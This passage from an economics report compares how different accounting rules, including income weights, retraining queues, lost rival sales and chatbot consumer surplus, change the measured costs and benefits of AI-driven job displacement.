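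The later reviews of the circular mostly support keeping income weights out of the total. Viscusi calls them arbitrary. A person may value each extra dollar less than the last, but economists have much weaker evidence for comparing the value of a dollar between people. Viscusi adds that agencies already favour poorer groups by using one average value for preventing a death, which is 1.9 times what workers near the bottom of the pay scale would pay. That is a fair point about safety rules, but it doesn't apply to lost wages, which enter an analysis at their actual amount.

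Cordes (2026) also wants agencies to keep efficiency and fairness apart, by showing the unweighted result first and then either a weighted one or a plain description of who gains and loses. Viscusi wants every agency to report effects for the same set of income groups, so that readers can compare rules. For displacement, that would already be a large improvement on a single net figure, because most of the dispute is about money that moves between groups. If an analyst wants one weighted total, Hendren's weights seem easier to defend than OMB's, because they depend on what governments can do for the losers.

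### A firm that sells AI and cares who loses

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) apply income weights to AI. They consider a firm that is the only seller of an AI system able to do a particular job, and ask what price it should charge if it cares about society as well as profit. Restrepo is on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, one of the AI companies that say they care about both.

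A monopolist that wants only profit follows Lerner's rule, a standard result in economics:

(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ *e*

Here *e* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If *e* is 3, a system that costs $20,000 a year to run sells for $30,000. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a sum, *M*, of the firm's motives:

*M* = 1 − *μ* + *μG* + *λS*

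- The 1 is the profit motive.
- The −*μ* is efficiency. *μ* is how much the firm values a dollar for the average household, compared with a dollar of profit. A high price stops people from buying AI that is worth more to them than it costs to run, so a firm that values their welfare charges less.
- *μG* is distribution. *G* adds up the income weights of the households that do the job, relative to the average household, and divides by the amount of AI sold. It is positive if the workers come from poorer households, which raises the price, and negative if they come from richer ones.
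- *λS* is the penalty for disruption. *S* measures the fall in workers' pay as a percentage of what they earned before, and *λ* is how much the firm minds. The penalty leaves out any benefit that the same workers get from lower prices, so it always pushes the price up.

They applied the formula to 525 American occupations, using census survey data from 2017 to 2021. They assumed that in each occupation AI can do the work at half the cost of a worker, and that 4 percent of the remaining workers leave every year. They set *μ* at 0.5, so the firm would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of benefit for others. For income weights, they used those implied by the progressivity of the US tax system, an approach close to Hendren's.

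The table shows the markup, the percentage by which the price exceeds the running cost.

| What the firm cares about | Markup at launch, low-paid jobs | Markup at launch, high-paid jobs | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 32 percent | 32 percent | 50 percent |
| Profit and efficiency | 15 percent | 15 percent | 20 percent |
| Profit, efficiency and distribution | 15.1 percent | 14 percent | 20 percent |
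| Profit and disruption | Well above 32 percent | Above 32 percent | 50 percent |
| All four | 33 percent | 15 percent | 20 percent |

Suppose AI can do a $50,000 job at a cost of $25,000. In the model, a firm that wants only profit charges $33,000, and one that also values efficiency charges $28,750. Buyers treat human and AI work as identical, so workers who stay in the job must accept the AI's price as their pay. The lower price therefore cuts their pay by another $4,250 a year. Even so, adding a concern for poorer households to the firm's goals hardly changes the price.

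### Why distribution matters so little in the model

The workers lose much less than everyone else gains because AI makes the work so much cheaper that people buy far more of it. At the lower price, the firm sells four times as much work as the human workers used to do. When the price falls by $1, buyers save $1 on each of five units of work, four from AI and one from people, so the workers bear a fifth of the cost of that saving and the firm bears the rest. Cheaper AI also creates new sales, and the gain from those grows with the amount of AI in use, but the fall in workers' pay is limited.

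Low-paid workers do not live mainly in poor households. Cashiers are among the worst-paid 5 percent of occupations, yet the average cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, often with a better-paid partner or parent. Many of the poorest households have no earnings at all, so they have no wages to lose to AI. Under Lehr and Restrepo's weights, raising pay by a dollar in the lowest-paid jobs has a distributional benefit of only about one cent. In the best-paid jobs it has a penalty of 12 cents, because those workers do live in rich households, with the average economist's at the 90th percentile.

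With these numbers in the formula, efficiency lowers *M* by 0.5. Distribution raises it by about 0.001 for the lowest-paid jobs and lowers it by about 0.015 for the best-paid ones.

The income weights in Lehr and Restrepo's model are mild, however. A dollar for the poorest households counts for about 1.6 times as much as a dollar for the richest. Lehr and Restrepo also tried a firm whose preferences were ten times as strong, and the markup for low-paid jobs rose by one percentage point. Even then, a dollar for the poorest households counts for about 1.5 times as much as one for the average household, while the US guidance gives a weight of 2.6 at half the median income. If every worker in an occupation had that weight of 2.6, the markup in the model would be about 24 percent, which is clearly above 15 percent but still below what a profit-seeking monopolist would charge.

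Two of the model's assumptions probably make AI look more beneficial than it is. The first is that every household buys the same amount of what the AI produces, so a cheaper legal contract saves a poor family as much as a rich one. In practice, richer households may buy more. The second is that all workers keep working, at lower pay or in other jobs, so the model leaves out the months of unemployment that follow real layoffs.

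### When the penalty for disruption reverses the advice

The penalty has much more effect than the income weights. For AI that replaces low-paid workers, the penalty fully offsets the efficiency motive at launch, and a firm that cares about all four things charges slightly more than one that cares only about profit. A firm that values only profit and stability charges more than the monopoly price in every occupation. Low-paid jobs get the strongest protection because the same dollar loss is a larger share of a lower wage.

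The penalty would be hard to justify in a cost-benefit analysis. The firm's concern for welfare already includes the workers' lost wages, so at *μ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.5 the firm counts the average displaced worker's lost dollar about twice. That is double counting if the penalty measures money. Lehr and Restrepo offer other reasons for the penalty, including people's strong dislike of pay cuts, the status that goes with a good wage, and the firm's interest in avoiding public anger. The first two are real harms that earnings data miss, and an analyst could include them separately, but public anger is a cost to the company.

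The penalty fades as workers leave the occupation, and half of them leave within about 17 years. It also matters less when AI is cheaper. If AI does the work for a fifth of a worker's cost instead of half, a firm that cares about disruption charges almost the same price as one that does not.

The penalty matters more when AI sellers compete. A monopolist already restricts AI by charging a high price, which protects workers at customers' expense, so a lower price would usually benefit society. If several firms sell the same AI, competition has already brought the price close to cost, and lowering it further would gain little. The remaining reasons to change the price are distribution and disruption, and for low-paid jobs both favour raising it. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a government that controlled the supply of AI and valued welfare and stability equally would add 7 percent to the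 price of AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and less than 1 percent for the best-paid. Both additions are small, like the best robot taxes, and would fall to zero over time. Lehr and Restrepo's argument against adding a tax to a monopolist's price is convincing only where the seller is a monopolist.

### Whose jobs AI can do

Lehr and Restrepo's 525 cases are hypothetical, and employers will not replace cashiers and economists at the same rate. To check whether the occupations at greatest risk are different, they used a 2023 estimate of the share of each occupation's main tasks that software built on large language models could do. The most exposed occupations had average income weights close to zero, and the cost of disruption did not vary with exposure either. Exposed jobs are spread across the income distribution, whereas automation since 1980 lowered the pay of less educated men.

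Exposure measures what AI could do, so it may be a poor guide to whom employers dismiss. An average over an occupation also hides differences among its workers. The 6.1 million exposed Americans with little capacity to adapt could lose far more than a typical worker in the same income group.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, sort workers by role instead of income. Some do work that AI can replace, such as customer service, translation and routine coding. Others build AI, and a third group, including nurses and managers, uses it without being replaced by it. As AI improves, the pay of replaceable workers falls in line with the price of AI. The pay of those who build AI rises faster than GDP because the rest of the economy has to compete for them, and the third group's pay rises with GDP.

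In one of their numerical examples, the choice of weights determines whether the change brought by AI passes a cost-benefit test. The three groups are the same size and earn the same before AI arrives. When AI is 50 percent more productive than the minimum needed for anyone to use it, GDP is 5.5 percent higher. Replaceable workers earn 35 percent less, AI builders earn 46 percent more, and the others earn 5.5 percent more. Without weights, the change passes. At *ε* = 1.0 the gains and losses cancel exactly. At *ε* = 1.4 the change fails, because the weighted loss is 47 percent of a year's pay and the weighted gains total only 40 percent.

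In Jackson and Kanik's model, a tax of 24 percent on the AI builders would restore the replaceable workers' old pay and still leave the builders 11 percent better off than before. Nobody would then lose, so the change would pass a cost-benefit test at any income weights. The model assumes that people work just as much however high their taxes are. A real tax would discourage some work, so it would have to be somewhat higher and would waste some of the gain. Jackson and Kanik also find that a monopoly seller slows the adoption of AI, so replaceable workers' pay falls less but there is less gain to share. At first, the monopolist's profit is too small to compensate the workers by itself.

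In the paper's example, everyone starts on the same pay. If the replaceable workers had started as the best paid, the weights would have favoured AI. Suppose a translator's household earning $50,000 and a lawyer's household earning $200,000 each lose $10,000 a year because of AI. At the 2023 weights, the translator's loss counts as $17,600 and the lawyer's as $2,500. Anyone who adopts income weights to make displacement count for more has to accept that they make some losses count for less. Larger losses narrow the gap, because each dollar the lawyer loses counts for more as the household's income falls, but they do not close it. If the lawyer's household dropped from $200,000 to $50,000, its $150,000 loss would count as only about $94,000.

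## AI layoffs: costs that employers do not bear

Income weights change how much a displaced worker's dollar counts, but the calculation still covers only the worker, the employer, its customers and the AI vendor. Two economic models from 2026 include effects on other people. In one, each layoff lengthens the wait for everybody else who needs retraining. In the other, each layoff reduces rival companies' sales. Employers do not bear either effect, so both are externalities. A longer wait uses up people's working time, so it is clearly a real resource cost. The lost sales are harder to classify, because some of the money may go to somebody else.

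### The same automation at two speeds

In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) fixes how much work AI will eventually take over and asks what difference the speed of the change makes. In the main scenario, AI ends up doing 35 percent of all work. Employers have already made a tenth of that change when the model starts, so the remaining change displaces 31.5 percent of the workforce, however fast it happens.

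Adoption follows an S-shaped curve:

speed of adoption = *κ* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of the eventual change that has already happened, and *κ* sets the pace. Adoption starts slowly, is fastest when *a* reaches one half, and then slows as fewer jobs are left to automate. If *κ* is 0.30, *a* takes 14.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, and employers displace 2.6 percent of the workforce a year at the peak. If *κ* is 1, the rise takes 4.4 years, and employers displace 8.75 percent of the workforce a year at the peak.

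In a workforce of 170 million, roughly the size of the US workforce, those peaks would mean about 4.5 million and 15 million people a year. The latest official survey counted 3.3 million long-serving American workers displaced over three years, or about 1.1 million a year, so even the slow path would be a large increase.

### A limit on retraining

Displaced workers in the model have to find or train for other work, and only so many can finish in a year, because instructors, training places and counsellors are scarce:

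people finishing per year = *Z* × (1 − *e*^(−1.26 × *Q* ÷ *Z*))

*Q* is the number of people in the queue and *Z* is the maximum number who could finish in a year. The 1.26 comes from the records of federal training programmes for displaced workers. It means that with almost no queue, people take nine or ten months on average to finish and find work.

The main scenario sets *Z* at 2.6 percent of the workforce, the same as peak displacement on the slow path. The table shows the formula's results at this value for queues of different lengths.

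| People in the queue, as a share of the workforce | Share of the workforce finishing per year | Average time to finish if the queue stays that long |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Almost none | 9.5 months |
| 1 percent | 1.0 percent | 1 year |
| 5 percent | 2.4 percent | 2.1 years |
| 10 percent | 2.6 percent | 3.8 years |

Doubling the queue from 5 to 10 percent adds almost nothing to the number who finish, so nearly all the extra people just wait.

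### Giving up on work

While they wait, workers occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force with some support. For people in mid-career this is usually disability insurance, and for older people it is retirement. They take it if the benefits and free time are worth more to them than staying in the queue. Staying is less attractive when the queue is long, or when workers expect to compete for the same jobs with many others who finish at the same time.

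Levy Yeyati used two pieces of evidence to judge how readily displaced workers leave the labour force. The first is a 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced Americans. Of those who had either found work or left the labour force, about 8 percent had left. The share was under 4 percent for people below 35 and over 18 percent for those aged 55 to 67. The second is that after the 2008 financial crisis, long-term unemployed people who could claim ten more weeks of unemployment benefit were about half a percentage point less likely to leave the labour force in any given month, so some people keep looking for work when their prospects while unemployed improve.

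On the slow path, 8.0 percent of displaced workers leave the workforce permanently, which matches the survey's figure. On the fast path, 26.0 percent leave. In a workforce of 170 million, that is about 4 million people on the slow path and about 14 million on the fast path, although AI eventually takes over the same jobs on both. With half as much retraining capacity, the shares rise to 24.4 percent on the slow path and 45.3 percent on the fast path.

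### How much productivity the faster path needs

The fast path also has a benefit, because the country gets AI's extra output sooner. Levy Yeyati compares the two with this formula:

welfare = *g* × *B* − (1 − *n*) × *D* − *U*

- *g* is the rise in output per worker once adoption is complete, after paying for the technology.
- *B* measures how soon the gain arrives.
- *D* is the pay that people who leave the labour force would otherwise have earned.
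- *U* is the pay that people forgo while they search or retrain.
- *n* is the value of nonwork as a share of pay, which Levy Yeyati sets at 0.58.

The formula leaves out disability and unemployment benefits because they are transfers. If a worker who would have earned $50,000 a year leaves the labour force, society loses $50,000 of output and gains free time worth $29,000, a net loss of $21,000 a year. An analysis that measured only market output would set *n* at zero and count the whole $50,000 as a loss.

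The faster path pays for itself if AI raises output per worker by at least 7.2 percent by the welfare measure, or 12.0 percent by market output. Both are one-off rises in the level of productivity, not annual growth rates. The components Levy Yeyati reports for the market-output figure reduce to a simple approximation:

gain needed, in percent = 3.8 + 8.1 × (1 − *n*)

The fast path needs a productivity gain of 3.8 percent to cover the extra time in the queue and another 8.1 percent to cover the output of the people who leave. The value of nonwork affects only the second part, so the fast path still needs a gain of nearly 4 percent no matter how highly an analyst values the free time of people who leave.

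### What the value of free time decides

The 0.58 comes from an experiment by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais, who offered job applicants randomly chosen combinations of pay and hours and used their choices to infer what time off was worth to them. A broader estimate, which adds the cost of commuting and child care and the benefits people give up by working, is 0.72. Levy Yeyati also tries 0.30, because people who have just applied for a job may differ from people who will never work again.

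The table compares the required gain with two OECD estimates of extra productivity growth, 0.4 and 0.9 percent a year, which compound to 4.07 and 9.37 percent over ten years. The rows for one-third and one-half use the approximation above.

| Value of nonwork as a share of pay | Where the figure comes from | Gain needed | Is 4.07 percent enough? | Is 9.37 percent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Market output only | 12.0 percent | No | No |
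| 0.30 | Levy Yeyati's low case | 9.5 percent | No | No |
| 0.33 | Autor and colleagues, on Chinese imports | 9.2 percent | No | Just |
| 0.50 | Haveman and Weimer, on environmental rules | 7.9 percent | No | Yes |
| 0.58 | Mas and Pallais | 7.2 percent | No | Yes |
| 0.72 | Mas and Pallais, broader version | 6.1 percent | No | Yes |

With the higher estimate, the fast path passes the cost-benefit test only if free time is worth more than about 31 percent of pay. With the lower estimate, free time would have to be worth about 97 percent of pay. A third estimate, based on the hours workers say AI saves them, is only 1.4 percent, and with it the fast path fails whatever free time is worth.

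The value of free time is probably below 0.58 for people who leave work for good. Someone with no job has far more free time than someone choosing between a 20-hour and a 40-hour week, and each extra hour is likely to be worth less. The figure also leaves out the damage to health and standing that Sunstein and others describe.

Two other choices affect the required gain about as much. Levy Yeyati gives no value to free time in the queue, reasoning that people spend it searching and studying. Valuing that time at 0.58 as well would lower the required gain to about 5.0 percent. The formula also ignores the economic activity lost when governments raise taxes to pay for benefits. Suppose a $50,000 worker who leaves receives $18,000 a year in disability benefits, and raising each dollar costs 40 cents in lost activity, as Autor and colleagues assumed. That adds $7,200 a year to the $21,000 loss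 and raises the required gain to about 8.4 percent.

None of these changes alters the conclusion for either OECD estimate, so the disagreement over how much AI will raise productivity matters more here than the disagreement over free time.

The required gain also depends on how much work AI automates. If AI eventually does 25 percent of all work instead of 35, the required gain falls to 3.8 percent, and the OECD's lower estimate of 4.07 percent looks sufficient. But less automation should also mean a smaller gain, and reducing the estimate in proportion gives 2.9 percent, which again falls short. More capable AI could bring a larger gain than the OECD estimated in 2024, but it would probably also displace more people. If AI does 45 percent of all work, the faster path requires a gain of 9.9 percent by the welfare measure and 17.4 percent by market output.

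### One more layoff at the peak

In the same model, displacing one more person at the peak of the slow path costs society 2.51 years of average earnings. The displaced worker's own wait for a job, and the chance of leaving the workforce for good, account for 1.22 years. The remaining 1.29 years fall on other workers, who wait longer because the queue for jobs has grown and sometimes give up as a result.

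If average earnings are $50,000, the total is $125,500, of which other workers bear $64,500. Levy Yeyati discounts these amounts to the start of the transition, about seven years before the peak. The total is about $168,000 if it is valued at the time of the layoff.

Unlike the bookkeepers' lower pay, this harm isn't a transfer, because nobody gains when a course is full and applicants wait another six months. The model also includes the fall in pay when many people retrain for the same jobs, because lower pay leads some of them to leave the labour force, but it doesn't count that fall as a separate loss to society.

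Delaying a layoff can therefore be worthwhile. If the employer waits five years, until the queue has shortened, the layoff's total cost falls from 2.51 to 1.22 years of earnings. For the $50,000 worker, the delay saves society $64,500 (matching the earlier figure by coincidence), but society loses what the AI system would have saved in those five years. The gain and the loss, discounted in the same way, are equal if the system saves about $19,000 a year.

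In the example of the 100 workers, the $20,000 system saves $30,000 a year per job, so society does better if the company installs it immediately. A $42,000 system saves only $8,000, so society does better if the company waits. But the company has no reason to wait, because it bears none of the costs that displacement imposes on the workers.

Severance pay would make employers bear only part of the cost of layoffs. If a company had to compensate each laid-off worker for their full loss, it would postpone systems that save less than about $6,800 a year. It would still adopt the $42,000 system too early, because severance does not compensate the people behind that worker in the queue for training. More training places would help them. Doubling training capacity cuts the cost to other workers from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31, while halving capacity raises it to 1.85.

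### Nobody has measured the queue

The main weakness, as Levy Yeyati acknowledges, is that nobody knows how many people a country can retrain and place in a year. The 2.6 percent figure and the shape of the curve are both assumptions. The main federal programme for displaced workers trained 37,119 of them in the year to mid-2025, about 0.02 percent of the workforce, but most people change jobs without a government programme.

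The gain required to justify fast adoption is 3.4 percent with twice the assumed retraining capacity and 9.0 percent with half of it. But with a sixth of the assumed capacity, it falls to 7.6 percent, because so many people leave the labour force even on the slow path that speeding up does less additional damage. A government with hardly any retraining could therefore find fast adoption easier to justify than one with a modest programme, although its displaced workers would fare worse at either speed. The threshold helps in choosing between two speeds, but a low threshold doesn't show that a country is ready for AI.

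Capacity would also grow if the need for it grew. If capacity grew 5 percent a year, the required gain would fall only slightly, to 6.5 percent. Much faster growth, perhaps with AI doing some of the teaching, would lower it further.

The model covers only part of the economy. Levy Yeyati adds the productivity gain separately, so it does not raise the demand for nurses or builders in the model. A booming economy might therefore absorb displaced workers faster than the formula allows. Employers could also shrink their workforces partly by hiring less, but in the model every automated job puts a worker in the queue.

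Levy Yeyati's model has other omissions that make the fast path look better than it is. It leaves out the job-specific skills that workers lose in a layoff, which the studies of displaced workers suggest are valuable. It also has no income weights and no limits on borrowing, and borrowing limits led Beraja and Zorzi to favour slower automation.

### Layoffs that cost other companies their customers

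*The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by Falk and Tsoukalas, argues that layoffs reduce rivals' sales. A company that dismisses workers saves their wages, but those workers then buy less, and other companies lose most of those sales. Each company considers only its own lost sales when deciding whether to lay off workers.

The model has *N* identical companies in one industry. Automating a job saves *s*, the wage less the cost of the AI. It also removes sales of

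*ℓ* = *λ* × (1 − *η*) × wage

where *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products, and *η* is the share of the old wage that displaced workers recover from new jobs, benefits or other sources. The company that automates bears 1/*N* of the lost sales. So it gains *s* − *ℓ*/*N*, while all the companies together gain *s* − *ℓ*.

Suppose there are ten companies, each job pays $50,000, workers spend 60 percent of their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay. Each layoff then reduces the industry's sales by $21,000, and the company that made the layoff loses $2,100 of that.

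| Cost of the AI system | Saving | Gain to the company that automates | Gain to all ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 a year | $30,000 | $27,900 | $9,000 |
| $42,000 a year | $8,000 | $5,900 | −$13,000 |

All ten companies install the $42,000 system and end up with lower profits than if none had. An agreement not to automate would not last, because each company does better by automating no matter what the others do.

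Companies can also automate too much with the $20,000 system, since some jobs are harder to automate than others. A company acting alone would spend up to $27,900 a year on fitting the system to a job that is hard to automate, while the ten companies acting together would spend at most $9,000.

Excessive automation is worse when there are more competitors, because each company bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist bears all of them, so it has no reason to automate too much. Better AI also makes the problem worse. A company whose AI produces more output can take customers from its rivals, but when every company does the same, none gains market share.

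### A tax on automated jobs

Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax equal to the sales that other companies lose when one company automates a job, *ℓ* × (1 − 1/*N*). In the example, the tax is $18,900 a year per job. With the tax, the $42,000 system loses money and the $20,000 system still saves money, so each company makes the choice that suits all ten. If displaced workers earned more in their new jobs than in their old ones, layoffs would add to sales, and the same formula would give a subsidy.

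According to the paper, other policies cannot fully correct the problem. A tax on profits takes the same proportion whether or not a company automates, and a universal basic income adds the same amount to its sales either way, so neither changes which choice is more profitable.

Forward Future, an AI newsletter, objects that the conclusion about basic income follows directly from modeling it as a constant. The objection is correct, and Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the result doesn't apply to every design. Payments that go only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, reduce the incentive in their model because they replace some of the lost spending. If such payments let workers recover 65 percent of their pay instead of 30 percent, each layoff would reduce sales by $10,500 instead of $21,000.

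The tax may raise less money than one would expect from its rate. As *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) points out, a tax that deters automation shrinks its own base, and it collects nothing if it deters automation completely. In the example, the government would collect $18,900 for each job lost to the $20,000 system and nothing from companies that decided against the $42,000 one. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would help the people displaced by the cheaper system.

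In the newsletter Unpopular Front, John Ganz accepts the mechanism and compares it to Marx's account of competition forcing companies into ruinous investment, but he calls the tax "kind of milquetoast". He wants society to decide together how quickly to automate. A public body making that decision would still need to estimate the harm from each layoff, and the size of that harm is the disputed part of the model.

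### Are lost sales a loss to society?

In a cost-benefit analysis, the $21,000 is not automatically a cost. Under the counting rule, society gains *V* − *C*, where *V* is the value of what the displaced workers do next and *C* is the cost of the AI. If the 30 percent of pay that they recover comes entirely from new work, and the rest of their time is worth half of what they used to earn for it, *V* is $15,000 plus $17,500, or $32,500. Society then gains $12,500 a year per job from the $20,000 system and loses $9,500 from the $42,000 system.

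These verdicts are the same as under the tax, and reaching them doesn't require counting anyone's lost sales. Subtracting the rivals' $21,000 as well would turn the first system's $12,500 gain into an $8,500 loss.

Whether to subtract rivals' losses when displaced workers spend less depends on what happens to the goods those workers stop buying. In Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, AI does exactly what the workers did, so the industry produces as much as before and sells it for less. Buyers gain what rivals lose, which makes the loss a transfer. Falk and Tsoukalas add up workers' incomes and companies' profits but not what buyers save. They acknowledge that, when AI raises output, their totals understate the gain in what people can consume.

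Lost sales are a real cost if companies respond by cutting production and the people and machines that made the goods are left idle. The extra cost is the value of the idle labor and machine time, which is less than the full $21,000 because the companies also stop using materials that others can use.

### Owners spend, prices fall and central banks respond

The most common objection to the layoff trap is that the money doesn't disappear. An analyst named MacDonell, quoted by the investment website Finviz, argues that income from production goes to somebody, who will probably spend or invest it. MacDonell was responding to a different prediction of an AI slump.

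Falk and Tsoukalas found that owners' spending would remove the problem only if owners spent enough of their savings on the same industry's products. In the example, they would have to spend 70 percent of what they saved with the $20,000 system. With the $42,000 system, they would have to spend more than two and a half times what they saved, which is impossible.

This answers the objection for one industry but not for a whole economy. When the $42,000 system replaces a worker paid $50,000, $8,000 goes to the owners and $42,000 goes to the AI vendor, which pays chipmakers, power companies and engineers. In the model, the money paid for AI leaves the industry for good, but in the national total the whole $50,000 is still somebody's income. National spending falls only if the new recipients spend the money abroad, or if they save more of it than the worker did and nobody borrows the extra savings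 to invest.

A related objection is that cheaper output leads people to buy more and to want new things. According to Fortune (2026), an essay from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, calls the fear of an AI underclass a version of the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the mistaken idea that there is a fixed amount of work to do. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, lower prices let people buy more, but the industry's revenue stays the same because people spend a fixed share of their income on its products.

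These conclusions depend on that share being fixed. Lehr and Restrepo's model of AI pricing assumes nearly the opposite, that cheaper AI brings in so many new customers that sales of the work multiply. A large increase in use seems plausible for software or translation, but much less so for payroll processing, because a company needs only one payroll however cheap it becomes.

The third defence against a fall in total spending is the central bank, which can cut interest rates until households and companies spend more. MacDonell thinks the US Federal Reserve has room to do so. *The AI Layoff Trap* uses a single-period model, so it does not include interest rates.

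The Bank of Canada paper *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) models both AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. In the model, both kinds reduce the demand for labour in the short run, and unemployment can follow because employers seldom cut wages. Lenzu (2026) suggests in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* that, over a longer period, AI might also change the natural interest rate, the rate consistent with full employment. That rate could fall below zero if income moved from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who save more. Central banks find it hard to push their own rates that low, so the layoff trap would then be a real danger.

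As long as central banks can keep total spending up, an analyst should leave rivals' lost sales out of a national cost-benefit analysis. The analyst should still count the time displaced workers spend waiting for retraining, because a cut in interest rates creates more jobs but doesn't train a claims clerk to do them.

### When a whole town automates

The spending argument is stronger for a city or region, since money can easily leave it. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), a November reply to *The AI Layoff Trap*, models local service companies, such as law firms and design studios, that all use AI. Each company decides whether to keep a team of specialists working with AI or let AI replace most of the team. A team costs the same in good times and bad, but clients pay more for its work, so the company keeps more of each dollar of sales.

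Suppose a team of specialists costs a company $500,000 a year and lets it keep 20 cents more of each dollar of sales. The team pays for itself if sales exceed $2.5 million. Suppose the specialists also spend 80 percent of their pay at similar local companies. If every company keeps its team, each sells $2.7 million and each team is worth $540,000. If every company automates, each sells $400,000 less. At $2.3 million in sales, a team would be worth only $460,000, so no company would gain by rebuilding its team while the others stayed automated.

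The town can therefore settle in either situation, and companies earn more in the one with teams. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, automating is the better choice for a company whatever the others do, so there is only one outcome. Because of this difference, Falk and Tsoukalas's tax has to continue for as long as displaced workers' incomes stay lower, while Banerjee and Wang's policy has companies that automate pay those that keep their teams only until the teams are back. The policy needs no public money, and Banerjee and Wang compare it to the credits that carmakers with few electric vehicles buy from those with many.

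Banerjee and Wang also tested the common objections that falling wages or local ownership would solve the problem. If wages fall when companies automate, teams become cheaper, but workers have less to spend. Both outcomes remain possible as long as enough people stop working when pay drops. Local ownership doesn't solve the problem either, because AI fees leave the local economy whoever owns the companies. Under some conditions, local ownership makes the trap more likely.

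A town council has good reason to count this loss, but a national agency should not simply add up the losses of many towns. Some of the income that one town loses goes to people elsewhere, as with the foundry that moves from one county to another. The national loss is what remains after subtracting those gains, and Banerjee and Wang's model covers only one region.

None of these effects can be large until AI displaces many more people than it has so far. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs regards the layoffs as delayed and expects employers to keep hiring and firing few people for another year. If the layoffs do come, falling profits would be evidence of the layoff trap because, as Falk and Tsoukalas point out, ordinary competition between companies that cut their costs would not explain mass layoffs accompanied by falling profits. If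 there were a retraining queue, people would take longer to finish courses and find work as the number of displaced workers rose, and more of them would give up looking.

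## One AI forecast under different accounting rules

AI has displaced few people so far, so a verdict on it depends on a forecast and on the rules for adding up the forecast's costs and benefits. Two of the available measures of AI's benefits come from organisers of the July 2026 letter. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford estimate what chatbots are worth to the people who use them. Anton Korinek, who heads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, projects with colleagues what AI could do to GDP by 2030. An analyst has to subtract displaced workers' losses from the Stanford figure, but most of what society loses when they are idle already shows up as lower GDP.

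### What chatbots are worth to their users

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales are a poor guide to their value. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average user's consumer surplus. In March 2026 it was $124.50 a month:

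$124.50 × 12 months × 115 million users = $172 billion a year

The same calculation gave $116 billion for July 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, updates the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, because the average valuation fell slightly.

Half of users would have given up the tools for $11.48 a month or less, while 12 percent refused even $500. The calculation counts those who refused at $500 a month. If they would have held out for $1,000, the March total would be about $83 billion higher. The total could also be too high, because the question was hypothetical and people may name a higher price for something they don't actually have to give up.

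The survey measures how much money people would accept to give up a chatbot, whereas most estimates of displacement costs start from lost earnings. To measure benefits and costs the same way, an analyst would ask workers how much they would accept to lose their jobs. Many would probably want more than their lost pay because of the effects on health and standing that Sunstein describes.

The surplus is a gain to buyers, like the company's saving in the 100-worker example. Someone who translates a letter with a chatbot keeps the fee that a translator used to earn, so the translator's loss should be subtracted from the surplus. But the $183 billion leaves out whatever companies gain from AI, including the wages they save. Subtracting the losses from every AI layoff therefore counts losses without the matching savings, as SAFE did with freight, and understates AI's net benefit. If the surplus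 covers those losses anyway, including the companies' savings would only increase the net benefit.

### How many lost jobs would cancel $183 billion

The table applies the competing prices to a $50,000 job. Most are multiples of pay, so they need no adjustment for inflation. Masur and Posner's are in 2012 dollars. US consumer prices have risen roughly 45 percent since then, so their $100,000 becomes $145,000 and their $260,000 becomes $377,000.

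The weighted rows use the 2023 US formula and assume that chatbot users have median incomes. OMB exempted deaths from the weights, so in Masur and Posner's case the weights apply only to the $145,000 of earnings.

| Rule | Cost of one lost job | Lost jobs a year that would cancel $183 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No cost | $0 | No number would |
| Displaced-worker studies, unemployment below 5 percent | $53,000 | 3.5 million |
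| Displaced-worker studies, unemployment of 8 percent or more | $141,000 | 1.3 million |
| Masur and Posner, earnings only | $145,000 | 1.3 million |
| Bartik, a job that would have lasted indefinitely | $80,000 to $320,000 | 2.3 million to 570,000 |
| Masur and Posner, with external costs | $377,000 | 485,000 |
| Displaced-worker studies, below 5 percent, weighted for a household on $50,000 | $93,000 | 2.0 million |
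| The same, weighted for a household on $200,000 | $13,000 | 14 million |
| Masur and Posner, with external costs, weighted for a household on $50,000 | $487,000 | 376,000 |

At the old prices, about 660,000 lost jobs a year at $260,000 each, or 1.7 million at $100,000 each, would have cancelled March's $172 billion surplus. Using July's surplus raises these break-even numbers, but adjusting for inflation lowers them by more.

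About 1.1 million long-serving American workers lose their jobs each year, counting all causes. At Masur and Posner's higher cost per lost job, AI would have to cause layoffs equal to 44 percent of that total before the losses offset what chatbots are worth to their users. At the cost for jobs lost in good economic times, it would have to cause three times as many layoffs as that total.

### Layoffs so far, and people whom nobody hired

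Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 59,000 a year, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). They cost $3 billion a year at $53,000 each and $22 billion at $377,000, an eighth of the surplus. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may prefer not to mention it. But even at $377,000 each, the highest unweighted price, the true number of layoffs would have to be about eight times higher for the losses to equal what users gain.

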